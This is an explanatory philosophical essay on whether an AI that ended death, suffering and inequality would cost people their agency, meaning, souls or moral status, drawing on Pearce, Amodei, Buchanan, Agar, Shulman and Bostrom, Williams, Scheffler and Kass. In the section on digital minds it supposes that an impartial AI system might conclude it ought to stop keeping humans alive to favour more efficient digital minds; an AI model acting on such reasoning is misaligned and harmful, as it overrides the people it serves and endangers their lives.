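# If an AI Ended Death and Suffering, Could the Price Be Too High? Utopia and the Value of Human Souls

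## What is the bargain, and what does "soul" mean in it?

Philosophers and theologians have long asked whether a world without death and suffering would be good for human beings. Older writers mostly looked to God or political reform to bring about such a world, while more recent ones look to technology, and lately to artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, the bargain is a hypothetical exchange in which an AI system, acting without human instructions at each step, ends disease, death, suffering and inequality, but human beings lose something they may value more. The bargain doesn't require two parties or a formal agreement, since the loss might be a side effect that nobody noticed in time.

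Ending death means that nobody has to die of age, illness or injury, but it need not make dying impossible. Ending suffering goes further than ending pain, because people also suffer from grief and shame when their bodies are healthy. Ending inequality is the vaguest of the four goods, because people may be equal in wealth, health or power. A machine that ran everything could make all human beings equal in power by leaving them none. In this bargain, the AI also works as intended. An AI that deceived or killed people would be a different kind of danger, and nobody would call its world a utopia.

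Critics of such a future allege several losses. People might lose their agency, which is their ability to form their own aims and affect what happens by acting on them, alone or together. Their lives might lose meaning. Their spiritual life might fade once they had nothing left to pray for. They might lose their identity if the being who lives on for a thousand years is no longer the one the system saved. And their moral status, which means that others owe them something for their own sake, might diminish relative to that of a superior machine.

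### Who holds out such goods

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, the British philosopher David Pearce argued that biotechnology can and should abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals. Pearce is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to take human beyond their present biological limits. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he told Raal (2025) that he sees three ways to abolish suffering: electrodes, drugs and gene editing. Electrodes in the brain's reward system work on rats, which press a lever for stimulation until they collapse, but he concedes that the idea repels most people because it seems to make a mockery of human relationships and culture. He regards drugs as a stopgap. He prefers to edit the genome, beginning with a handful of genes for pain and mood, so that people are born with a higher hedonic set-point (the level of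 mood to which a person tends to return). They would still live in the real world and respond to it, on what he calls "gradients of bliss".

Pearce hopes that human beings will do this by upgrading themselves into superintelligences. He does not expect a machine to do it for us, and he doubts that any digital computer can have a unified conscious mind.

The autonomous system comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It describes an AI more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields, working unsupervised for days or weeks and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He reasoned that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries,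 which are often tools such as the gene editor CRISPR, so he thought a large supply of talent might raise the rate tenfold. He doubted that anyone could get a century's progress in a single year, because experiments on cells and animals have to wait for biological processes to run their course.

The results he listed were the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. After that, medicine might add years of life faster than people live them, and most people now alive could live as long as they wished, though he saw no guarantee that biology allows it. He called all of this guesswork. He also said that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits, which is a reason to read his own list with some care. He turned to the dangers in a follow-up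 essay, as Zvi notes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

Amodei addressed one of the alleged losses, the loss of meaning. He thought a task probably does not become meaningless just because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and this does not seem to trouble them. In his view, meaning comes mostly from human relationships. He found it harder to say how people would make a living, and said he wrote only a few pages on the subject because he lacked clear answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a whole book about meaning, *Deep Utopia*, in the same year.

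Neither man offers the whole bargain, in which an AI ends both death and suffering. Amodei's patients live longer but may still die, and he treats unequal access to the new medicine as a problem that people will have to solve. Pearce leaves the work of ending suffering to humans.

Medicine has not come near either. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) found that few AI drugs had reached clinical trials and that one, for the nerve disease ALS, had reached only an early-stage trial. Generate Biomedicines (2026) has an asthma antibody, which it says it engineered with AI, in two Phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally precede an application for approval. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no AI-discovered drug with full US approval in October 2026. The nearest candidate is a psoriasis pill from Takeda, with a decision due in early 2027,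 though its own discoverers play down the claim that it is an AI drug. The evidence is firmer in diagnosis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial against the standard double reading of mammograms. Among 105,934 women, 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that surfaced between screenings, against 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The researchers count the AI result as no worse.

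### Four senses of "soul"

So nobody can yet accept or refuse the bargain, but people can still ask what they would give up by accepting it. Those who answer "our souls" may mean very different things.

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes describes the soul as an immaterial substance that thinks, takes up no space and could exist without the body. Plato had argued for something similar in the *Phaedo*, where Socrates expects his soul to survive his execution. On this view, medicine cannot injure the soul, and ending death does not save it, because it would have outlived the body anyway. But if the system keeps people alive by replacing their brains with software, the soul might not transfer, and no observer could tell, because the replacement would talk and behave as before. Amodei thought such "mind uploading" was almost certainly possible in principle, though not within the ten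 years he considered. Pearce told Raal that he is sceptical of it.

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle defines the soul differently, as the form of a living body, roughly the organisation that makes the body alive and able to do what its kind does. If an eye were an animal, he writes, sight would be its soul. Thomas Aquinas adopted this view in the thirteenth century and added that the human soul survives death, but in an incomplete condition, because a soul without its body is not the whole person. On this account, the soul changes when the living body's powers change, rather than being a separate thing inside the body that could go missing. A geneticist who removes the capacity for pain therefore alters the soul, and the fear is that enough such edits would leave a different kind of creature. But disease damages the same powers, so an Aristotelian has reason to welcome most of the cures on Amodei's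 list.

In the Gospel of Mark, Jesus asks what it profits a man to gain the whole world and lose his own soul, and then what a man could give in exchange for it. The expected answer is "nothing". Kant later held, similarly, that whatever has dignity rather than a price has no equivalent. The Greek word in Mark, *psychē*, also means "life", and one verse earlier Jesus warns that whoever wants to save his *psychē* will lose it. Many Christian readers have understood the soul in this passage as a person's inner moral and spiritual life, which can be ruined while the body thrives. A machine could tempt people into that ruin, for instance by making patience and mercy seem pointless, but it could not ruin their souls without their consent. People already run this risk without a utopia. Amodei used the word in much this way when he wrote that too much time spent promoting one's own business is "bad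 for your soul", and he need not have meant anything religious by it.

"Soul" also has a secular sense, meaning whatever makes a person irreplaceable. In *A Common Humanity* (1999), the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita describes a woman mourning her own child who watches Vietnamese mothers grieve for theirs on television and remarks that it is different for them, since they can simply have more. She sees their pain but doesn't see that each dead child was irreplaceable, and one might say that she looks at these people as if they had no souls. In this sense, the bargain would threaten people's attachment to one another as irreplaceable individuals. If the system could supply a companion as good as any friend, people might begin to treat their friends as replaceable, even if nothing had changed in anyone's body or conscience. But people in a world that lets nobody die might instead take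 each person's irreplaceability more seriously than we do.

### Status, well-being and meaning

Talk of utopia also tends to conflate three concepts whose definitions have little in common. A being has moral status if others owe it something for its own sake. A statue has none, so a vandal who smashes it wrongs the owner and the public rather than the statue. Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Meaning in life is what makes a life significant or worthwhile, apart from how pleasant or moral it is.

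Nelson Mandela spent eighteen years of his imprisonment on Robben Island, many of them digging limestone in a quarry whose glare damaged his eyes. His well-being fell by any ordinary measure, but few people would say that his life lost its meaning there. His jailers denied his full moral status, but he still had it, which is why his treatment was wrong. Suppose the government had instead moved him to a comfortable villa and drugged him until he was content and forgot the struggle against apartheid. He would have felt well and kept his moral status, but his life would have lost its meaning. The bargain's critics fear something like this for everybody.

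How much well-being the man in the villa keeps depends on one's theory of well-being. A hedonist, who identifies it with pleasure and the absence of pain, will say that he is well off. Others think that knowledge and real achievement make a life better for the person living it, whether or not he enjoys them, and they will say that the man is badly off without knowing it. Pearce would question the example on different grounds. He told Raal that "the engine of meaning is pleasure", since depression drains life of meaning and intense pleasure makes an experience seem more significant. The point about depression is hard to dispute, but it concerns how meaningful a life *feels*, and the right drug could give the man in the villa that feeling too.

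### Three kinds of claim about a loss

Someone who says that people in a perfectly safe world would have no courage could mean one of three things. They could mean that courage logically cannot exist without the danger the system removes, which makes the loss constitutive. We can settle this by examining the concept of courage. They could mean that safety happens to prevent courage, which makes the loss causal, and a different design might avoid it. We can settle this by looking at the world. Or they could take the loss for granted and make the comparative claim that it outweighs what people gain. This requires a value judgement, which no discovery in biology can supply.

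Aristotle held that courage in the strict sense shows itself above all in the face of death in battle, and on that definition ending death would end courage. Most people use the word more broadly, for firmness in the face of any serious risk, including humiliation. Even then, the danger need not be real. A soldier who storms a trench, unaware that the enemy left an hour ago, has acted bravely. A person can also be brave without ever having to show it, as a glass can be fragile and never break. But people who know they are safe cannot, by definition, act bravely. Losing brave action would be a real loss, though a narrower one than losing courage altogether, and the system could avoid it only by leaving some danger in the world or by deceiving people about it.

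Aristotle also thought that people become brave by doing brave things. This is a causal claim about how people learn, and it might be false, or true only of people as they are now. Flight simulators already train pilots for emergencies without putting anyone at risk. A system that could adjust moods might produce steadiness under threat directly. Whether that steadiness would count as courage is again a question about the definition.

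Causal claims of this sort have a poor record in medicine. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recounts that during the nineteenth-century dispute over anaesthesia, the obstetrician Charles Meigs praised labour pains as "salutary", and in 1847 a New York medical journal aired the belief that surgery required pain. Pearce expects the belief that people need emotional pain to seem just as quaint one day. This precedent is a fair warning only against causal claims. Patients who recovered well from painless operations could refute the doctors of 1847, but no patient could show that people who know they are safe can act bravely.

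People seem to prize courage mainly as a response to dangers they would rather not have. Towns honour their firefighters but also install smoke alarms, and nobody proposes removing the alarms so that there will be more rescues. Pearce sometimes tests our attachment to suffering by asking people to imagine that humanity met an alien civilisation that had abolished it. He told Raal he doubted that more than a tiny fraction of people would seriously urge the aliens to bring suffering back. He takes this to show that our attachment is mere status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. The test is weaker than it looks, because reluctance to upset a settled and happy civilisation is also a preference for the status quo.

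Some people also seek out danger. Mountaineers know the risks and judge some worth taking, which is some evidence that danger can be part of a good life, at least for those who want it. The system could let them keep climbing, but it would also have to let them fall, because a climber who knows it will always catch her is in no danger.

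## Would human beings keep their moral status beside a superior machine?

A climber who can no longer fall has lost a risk that she wanted, but other people still owe her what they owed her before. Some critics of the bargain fear that human beings would lose this moral status too. If a machine outdid human beings at everything, its relationship to them might be roughly like their current relationship to chimpanzees, who have fared badly under human beings.

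Shepherd, in *Preliminaries*, calls moral status a kind of placeholder for the reasons we have to treat a being in certain ways. So we need to know what those reasons are before we can tell whether people would lose it. Philosophers and theologians mostly appeal to sentience, rational agency, membership of the human species, or the belief that God made human beings in his image.

### What the status rests on

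Sentience is the capacity to feel, especially pleasure and pain. Jeremy Bentham made it the test of animals' moral status in 1789, when he wrote that the question is whether they can suffer, rather than whether they can reason or talk. Idleness and dependence don't affect this capacity. A burn is as painful to a man who has never worked as it is to a surgeon, and it also hurts a newborn who depends on others for everything. The presence of a cleverer being would not make it hurt less. The bargain's promise to end suffering does raise a puzzle. If only the capacity to suffer counted, a system that removed it from people would also remove their moral status. But people living on Pearce's gradients of bliss could still enjoy things, so taking those enjoyments away could still wrong them.

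Kant based dignity on rational agency, roughly the capacity to act for reasons and to accept moral principles as binding. People keep that capacity, and therefore their status, while they sleep, and they would keep it through decades of leisure. They might lose their status if the capacity itself withered. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the Eloi descend from a leisured class that had overcome every hardship, and they have become pretty, gentle creatures with the minds of five-year-olds. Something would have to cause such a loss, probably over many generations or through deliberate editing, and a system that kept people thinking for themselves could avoid it.

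Species membership looks like an even safer basis for moral status, because a machine cannot make anybody less human by being better at things. But it is hard to explain why membership matters. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers human beings who are conscious but whose mental capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most developed animals. He thinks most people would let surgeons kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, yet nobody suggests killing one of these human beings, even to save several others. He believes that no one has reconciled the two judgements, and that campaigners for the rights of such people should, for consistency, move towards vegetarianism. Anyone who defends our treatment of chimpanzees by citing our superior minds gives a superior machine an argument for treating us the same way. Appealing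 to species instead avoids this, but still requires a reason why biology should count. It also cannot guarantee the status of people who replace their brains with software, since they may no longer belong to the species.

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his image and later forbids murder for that reason. If the image is a gift, or a relationship with God, no machine can revoke it. But some biblical scholars read the image as an office, because in the same passage God tells the first humans to rule over the other creatures, and ancient kings set up images of themselves to represent their authority. An AI that ran the planet would take that office from human beings. The prohibition on murder would still protect them, because it makes no exception for people who rule nothing.

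### Could a machine rank above persons?

Rational agency is the most troublesome of these grounds because some people have more of it than others. If more reason meant more status, good reasoners would outrank bad ones and a superintelligence would outrank us all. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls dealt with inequality among human beings with what he called a range property. Some points inside a circle lie nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. In the same way, for Rawls, everyone above a minimum level of moral capacity has equal status, however far above it they are.

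Allen Buchanan applied the idea to enhanced beings in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He asked whether genetic and cybernetic technology could create "post-persons", whose status would be higher than ours. He defined a person as a being that can reason about what to do, answer to others for its conduct and demand the same of them. Once a being passes this threshold, its status does not depend on how well it does these things. Improving the same capacities, he thought, would presumably yield "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". By the same logic, a machine that passed the threshold would have the same moral status as we do.

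The best evidence for the threshold is that people's powers of reasoning vary widely and we refuse to rank their moral status accordingly. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, shows that this evidence fits both a strong and a weak threshold, a distinction he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in capacity affects status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but a large enough one could. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school's placement test. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal, and there is still an advanced class. Every human being who has ever reached personhood might be in the intermediate class. We would be one another's equals on either view, so our equality is not evidence for one over the other.

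It is harder to say what a higher moral status would give the advanced class. Many philosophers hold that persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater good. Agar reports McMahan's reply that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that it could be right to kill a few innocent people to save very many in an extreme emergency, and Agar gives the example of sacrificing some workers at a nuclear plant to save the local town. Suppose that killing one innocent person could be justified only if it saved at least ten thousand lives. If it were still wrong to kill a superior being to save ten thousand of us, that being would be more inviolable than we are. This explains what a higher status could mean, but it gives no reason to think that any being would deserve one.

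Buchanan found the claim of a higher threshold unconvincing without a description of it, though he warned against mistaking a failure of imagination for incoherence. Agar's ingenious reply is that if the higher status depends on a cognitive capacity, anyone who fully understood that capacity would have it, so we should expect to be unable to describe it. He concedes that we would be just as unable to do so if no such status existed. To settle the question, he proposes that we defer to sincere minds far better than ours, as he defers to the mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1. But mathematicians can show a sceptic the proof, and they gain nothing from the answer. A machine that announced its own superior status would be judging its own case, and its sincerity might be very hard to check.

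The comparison with animals is also inconclusive. The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that post-persons would be as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this presupposes that Buchanan's assumption that persons are equal is false. Higher status is therefore conceivable, but the arguments for it are weak.

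If a moral status higher than ours did exist, human beings would still keep the status they have now. But it would become easier to justify sacrificing them, for instance in lethal experiments that benefited post-persons, the beings with the higher status. Agar concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong, and cites monkeys, which the arrival of human beings has plausibly made worse off. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea of higher status but rejects this conclusion. He replies that people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways, and morality might require them to compensate us. An AI that ended death and suffering seems to offer such compensation on a grand scale. Many people would accept a slightly greater liability to sacrifice in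 return for an end to disease and death, although this would not console anyone who was actually sacrificed.

Douglas also argues that the harm might be worth causing even without compensation. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but the persons would often live rich and fulfilling lives, and Douglas doubts that adding them would be wrong. This argument is less comforting for us, because we would be in the animals' position.

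### How people could lose nearly everything and keep their status

Human beings could fare very badly beside machines even if the machines had no higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status and "super-beneficiary" for one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The second idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to make them. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. A machine that felt nothing and wanted nothing would probably have no moral claim to resources.

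Conscious digital minds might copy themselves quickly, need few resources and think thousands of times faster than we do. They might also enjoy themselves more. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because an animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers would not have to build that imbalance into digital minds.

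Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human being alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If we call this amount one unit, a year of human life takes 12 units and a year of digital life takes a tenth of a unit. Suppose that 100 humans and 11,990 digital minds have 1,200 units between them for the coming year, which is exactly what the humans alone need. Suppose also that a year of life is as good for a digital mind as it is for a human.

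| How the community divides the energy | Each human lives for | Each digital mind lives for |
|---|---|---|
| To produce the most life in total | about 7 hours | 1 year |
| In equal shares | about 3 days | almost 12 months |
| To give everyone an equal length of life | 6 months | 6 months |

Under the first rule, a unit provides ten years of life if it goes to digital minds and one month if it goes to a human, so the digital minds come first and receive 1,199 units. The last unit provides one month of human life, or about seven hours each for a hundred people. The humans get so little because a year of human life takes 120 times as many units, not because it counts for less than a digital year in the calculation. Even the third rule protects them only while the number of digital minds stays the same. If the minds copied themselves until there were ten times as many, everybody would get about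 33 days.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us, individually and collectively. The distinction matters in this example because a single digital mind would take a tenth of a unit and leave nearly everything to the humans. Minds that need so little would do little harm unless there were many of them, whereas a true utility monster could do the damage alone.

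A simple utilitarian would have to accept the first rule and, as Shulman and Bostrom say, let humanity perish if it were no longer useful. They do not recommend this, and instead suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Both sides might find this nearly as good as having everything, if digital minds have made the world astronomically rich. The community in the example would need to be 10,000 times richer before 0.01% could keep its hundred humans alive. Shulman and Bostrom also think the law might limit copying. They argue that we would restrict human reproduction if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They are less sure how such an agreement could last once digital minds vastly outnumbered humans.

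By definition, the system in the bargain keeps people alive. But if it consisted of sentient minds, or could create them, prolonging each human life might mean giving up many digital lives, and an impartial system might conclude that it ought to stop keeping people alive.

### Does wanting to surpass humanity make some lives worth less?

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, Leo XIV (2026) argues that there is a different danger, which is that treating the human being as something to be surpassed makes some lives seem less worthy (paragraph 117). He still accepts the hope of becoming more than human through divine grace, which the same chapter presents as the authentic way to do so.

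The argument is logically incomplete. Parents often hope their children will surpass them, and a doctor can look for a cure for deafness while fully respecting deaf people. The conclusion follows only if a life's worth depends on the abilities that someone hopes to surpass. A transhumanist can reject that premise, as anyone who accepts Buchanan's threshold already does.

People can adopt the premise without noticing. Someone who thinks humanity needs surpassing because it is slow, forgetful and frail is treating these traits as defects, and a person with dementia has them to a greater degree than most. History gives reason to worry. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century. McMahan acknowledges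 that merely raising questions about the status of people with severe cognitive limitations could lead others to treat them worse. But he also reports that most people want society to spend significant resources on keeping them alive, so a culture that prizes intelligence can still protect people who have little of it. The Pope's conclusion is therefore a plausible causal claim about how people would come to see one another.

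People can seem less worthy without being less worthy. A society that came to despise people with dementia would not lower their moral status, just as Mandela's jailers did not lower his. Much the same holds for people who have no work left to do, who need a machine for every meal or who receive too small a share of the energy. They may have a serious complaint about fairness, the meaning of their lives or, if the machine also governs them, their standing as citizens. But nobody could wrong them unless they still had moral status. The Eloi are the hard case, because they can feel pain but a Kantian might deny that they are still persons.

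## Would a life without death lose anything that matters?

People can keep their moral status and still have lives that are bad for them. Several philosophers believe that anyone who lived long enough would end up with such a life, and that mortality is therefore good for us. Whether they are right depends a great deal on what "ending death" means.

### Three ways to end death

A life without death might mean agelessness, or immunity to ageing and disease. An ageless person could still die in an accident. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, call this "medical immortality" and think it is the only kind that humans can reasonably hope for outside religion. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that ageless people would live for 5,775 years on average before an accident killed them. If the yearly risk stayed constant, about 84% of them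 would reach the age of 1,000 and about 18% would reach 10,000.

Ending death might also mean making it optional. Accidents would no longer kill anybody, but people could end their lives when they wanted to. The bargain offers at least this much, since nobody would have to die, though dying could still be possible. An invulnerable person, by contrast, could not die even if a bomb hit her or she begged for death. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find this hard to imagine without a god to put her back together.

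### Would everyone get bored in the end?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams took the title of "The Makropulos Case" (1973) from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, receives an elixir of life from her father, a court physician, and stays 42 (37 in some versions of the play) for three hundred years. By the end she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

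His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that one will go on living. Somebody who wants to die may still want painkillers in the meantime. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to stay alive in the first place, such as wanting to see her children grow up or to finish a novel. For Williams, categorical desires make up a person's character. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the rest of the argument roughly as follows:

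1. Given enough time, a person will either satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has.
2. She will then either be intolerably bored or have acquired new categorical desires.
3. If she is intolerably bored, she has no reason to go on living.
4. If all her categorical desires are new, her life will have nothing to do with what she cares about now, so she has no reason now to want it.
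5. Either way, she has no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

In step 4, Williams doubted that a person could look forward to a life in which she had changed so much. He still thought she would be the same person, because, as Tanyi and Karlander (2013) point out in *Immortal Curiosity*, he took having the same body to be enough for that, though on other theories of personal identity it is not. Pereira and Timmerman illustrate the doubt with a case from McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty more happy years, but it would also make her hate the sports she likes, lose touch with her closest friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre. They expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

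David Benatar objects that this reasoning would also imply that a small child has no reason to grow up. She has none of the categorical desires she will have at forty, and might find them alienating if she could understand them, but she surely has reason to grow up. Her desires change gradually, whereas the cure works at once. Sophie-Grace Chappell argues that an immortal's desires would also change gradually, with projects that overlap like the threads in a rope. Marya Schechtman replies that people can lose themselves slowly as well as quickly, and Pereira and Timmerman imagine somebody gradually becoming a political extremist or a golf obsessive. These examples show that some changes would be bad for a person, but step 4 requires every complete change to be bad. Few adults who have dropped every ambition they had at ten think it would have been better for them to die then.

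John Martin Fischer rejects step 1. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which people want only once or a few times, from repeatable ones. Climbing Everest may be self-exhausting, while listening to a favourite song is repeatable, provided one does not play it on a loop. Fischer thinks that a varied and well-spaced supply of repeatable pleasures could give someone reason to live forever. He and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved drinking water after sixty-two years. Music, prayer and sex are better examples, because hardly anyone stays alive in order to drink water. Tanyi and Karlander object that the prospect of pleasure does not connect a future life to one's present character. That seems true of pleasure alone, but a woman who lives for music now and expects to go on loving it already has a reason to look forward to her future.

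Shelly Kagan doubts that such a love could last. He says that after seeing millions of great paintings, a person could still find unfamiliar ones, but none new enough to engage them again. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that people who say this are picturing life as a library with a fixed number of books. Writers keep producing novels, and people don't learn anything from one friendship that makes the next redundant. But their leading example of a project that never runs out is curing disease, because new diseases keep appearing. The bargain would remove that project, so they would have to rely on their other examples.

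Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa accept that an immortal would get bored but deny that this would make her life meaningless. As Tanyi and Karlander report it, their argument distinguishes situational boredom, which is tedium from repeating a particular experience, from habitual boredom, which is disaffection with life as a whole. Repetition explains situational boredom, but the withdrawal and alienation that Williams describes are habitual, and somebody can be tired of *Hamlet* without being tired of life. Tanyi and Karlander answer that for Williams boredom is only a symptom, and that the immortal is bored because she has correctly noticed how little is left for her to want. Showing that the symptom is mild would not show that her life is any richer. This seems right, so the dispute comes back to whether step 1 is true.

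Tanyi and Karlander also think that step 1 is false, because of curiosity. They mean the wish to see what happens next more than the desire to collect facts. Nobody can ever finish satisfying that wish, and it would suit people living under the bargain because it doesn't require them to do anything useful, though it does require the world to keep producing surprises.

No one has lived long enough to test any of this; the oldest person on record died at 122. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think three hundred years is far too short a time to run out of things to live for. But some of the philosophers Greene responds to in *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017) think boredom would be unavoidable in any life significantly longer than ours. Gorman concludes that a few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Pereira and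 Timmerman reply that declining the bet is just as risky, because one might miss an infinite amount of good. If immortality could bring either infinite boredom or infinite happiness, calculating expected value may not be able to settle the matter.

But people would have to make this bet only if they could never change their minds. Tanyi and Karlander distinguish "total" immortality, which is chosen once and for all, from "serial" immortality, in which people decide at regular intervals whether to continue. Elina had the serial kind, and she stopped taking the elixir when she tired of her life. Even if Williams was right about everything, he showed only that people with the option to die would eventually take it, perhaps after several good centuries. His argument is therefore a strong reason not to make people unable to die, but only a weak reason to refuse the bargain.

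Choosing to leave an ageless life might be harder than it sounds. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001), the American physician and bioethicist Leon Kass opposes the conquest of death and quotes Montaigne's remark that sickness gave him a certain disdain for life. Healthy people cling to life, so there is a real risk that agelessness would cause a woman to spend centuries in an existence that no longer interested her but that she was afraid to end.

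### Do people need to run out of time?

Todd May and Martha Nussbaum worry instead that people with unlimited time might still care about things but never get round to them. May gave up being a novelist to become a philosopher. Had he been immortal, he could have been both in turn, and he thinks his choices would have mattered less. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that ageless people could not safely put anything off, because any of them might die tomorrow. They add that we live much longer than people did 150 years ago without becoming listless. This comparison is of limited help, since much of the gain in average lifespan came from saving children, and adult life expectancy has risen less.

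Samuel Scheffler makes a more radical claim in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He agrees with Williams that we should not want to live forever, but he thinks living forever would threaten our ability to value anything at all. He argues that valuing something partly means giving it priority over other things, and that people need priorities because they do not have time for everything. He adds that a human life has stages, such as childhood and old age, each with its own tasks. Ideas like health and safety also make sense to us only because we can fall ill and come to harm, and death is the most extreme harm. In his view, a creature without these limits might go on existing, but it would not have anything like our values. Scheffler is claiming that such limits are part of what makes valuing possible, so a better design for immortal life could not avoid the problem.

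It is less clear that the limit has to be death. An invulnerable woman still has to choose if her daughter's wedding and her son's first concert fall on the same afternoon. In Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's example, a father who wants to see his child's first steps has to be there that year, however long they both live. Scheffler could reply that missing one event matters little to somebody who will attend infinitely many. May similarly says that an immortal could always find the same kind of friendship with someone else. But this treats friends as replaceable, which is the mistake the grieving woman makes in Gaita's story. If the daughter's wedding is irreplaceable, later weddings will not make up for missing it.

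Scheffler's point about harm also seems to require only the risk of serious loss, which could exist without death. People who could not die could still lose a friend's love or their own self-respect, and they would have reason to guard both. They would have nothing to guard only if the system removed every serious loss. The bargain comes closer to this than agelessness does, because it also promises to end suffering. Of his points, the one about stages applies most directly to agelessness, which would abolish old age even if everyone still died in accidents. That would change the shape of a life, but a life could still have some shape, because people also mark their lives by apprenticeships, marriages and the birth of grandchildren.

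Kass tries to show, without appealing to religion, that mortality gives each of us four goods. These goods depend on rather different things.

The first is interest and engagement. Kass asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis, or whether Don Juan would be happier if he had seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000. Perhaps not, but losing interest in tennis is a reason to retire from it rather than to die.

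Kass calls the second good seriousness and aspiration. He says mortals have depth because they have a deadline, while Homer's gods flit from one passion to another. This is a causal claim, and Kass makes exceptions for the desire to understand and for the best friendships. The claim is also about deadlines in general, and deadlines other than death can motivate people too, as when a student works on Thursday night because her essay is due on Friday.

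Kass also thinks that beauty and love depend on transience, and that we treasure flowers because they wither. But an ageless person could still watch flowers wither, and people already find beauty in mountains that will outlast them by millions of years. Kass asks how deeply one deathless being could love another, but ageless lovers could still lose each other to an accident or a new partner.

Virtue is the hardest case. Kass says that immortals cannot be noble, because they cannot give their lives. Invulnerable people could not, but people who merely do not age could still die for others, and would give up thousands of years rather than a few decades. If death were optional, people could still die for a cause, but nobody would need anyone to die to save them. Sacrificing one's life would then lose its purpose, which is a constitutive loss. People could still be generous by giving up time,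 comfort or reputation for one another.

Kass has a better argument that is not among the four goods. He thinks that people who want to live forever are refusing to make way for their children, and that children bring a freshness and boldness that most adults lose long before they die. He is partly right. If ageless people lived for 5,775 years on average, a stable population of eight billion would have room for about 1.4 million births a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. If nobody died, it would have no room for births at all. A world almost without children would be a grave loss, whether or not adults kept their sense of urgency. Unlike the argument from urgency, this one does show that people must die or have far fewer children, unless the population can keep growing. A system that restored the minds as well as the bodies of the old might bring back some of the boldness, but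 the loss of children would remain.

### The case for ending death

Nick Bostrom thinks people praise mortality mainly because they have had no choice about it. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon demands ten thousand people a day, and the king builds a railway to deliver them. Wise men say the dragon is part of the natural order. The king's adviser on morality calls the finitude of human life a blessing for everyone, whether they know it or not, which is almost word for word what Kass wrote. When engineers kill the dragon with a missile, the king laments the millions who died while his people hesitated.

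The dragon stands for ageing, so the fable is an argument for agelessness rather than invulnerability. It works well as a warning against accepting a horror just because it is familiar. But the dragon's victims get nothing from it, whereas Kass believes that we gain a good deal from mortality. Someone who agrees with him can accept everything Bostrom says about dragons and still deny that ageing is like them.

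Bostrom and Toby Ord offered a more careful argument in "The Reversal Test" (2006). They suggest asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If that would be bad too, the person has to explain why the present amount is about the best. Otherwise we may suspect status quo bias. A critic who thinks a lifespan of 160 years would be worse than one of 80 probably doesn't think 40 would be better still. The critic must then believe that 80 is near the ideal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The same question applies to Kass's tennis players, since he does not suggest that they would be better off with 25% less tennis.

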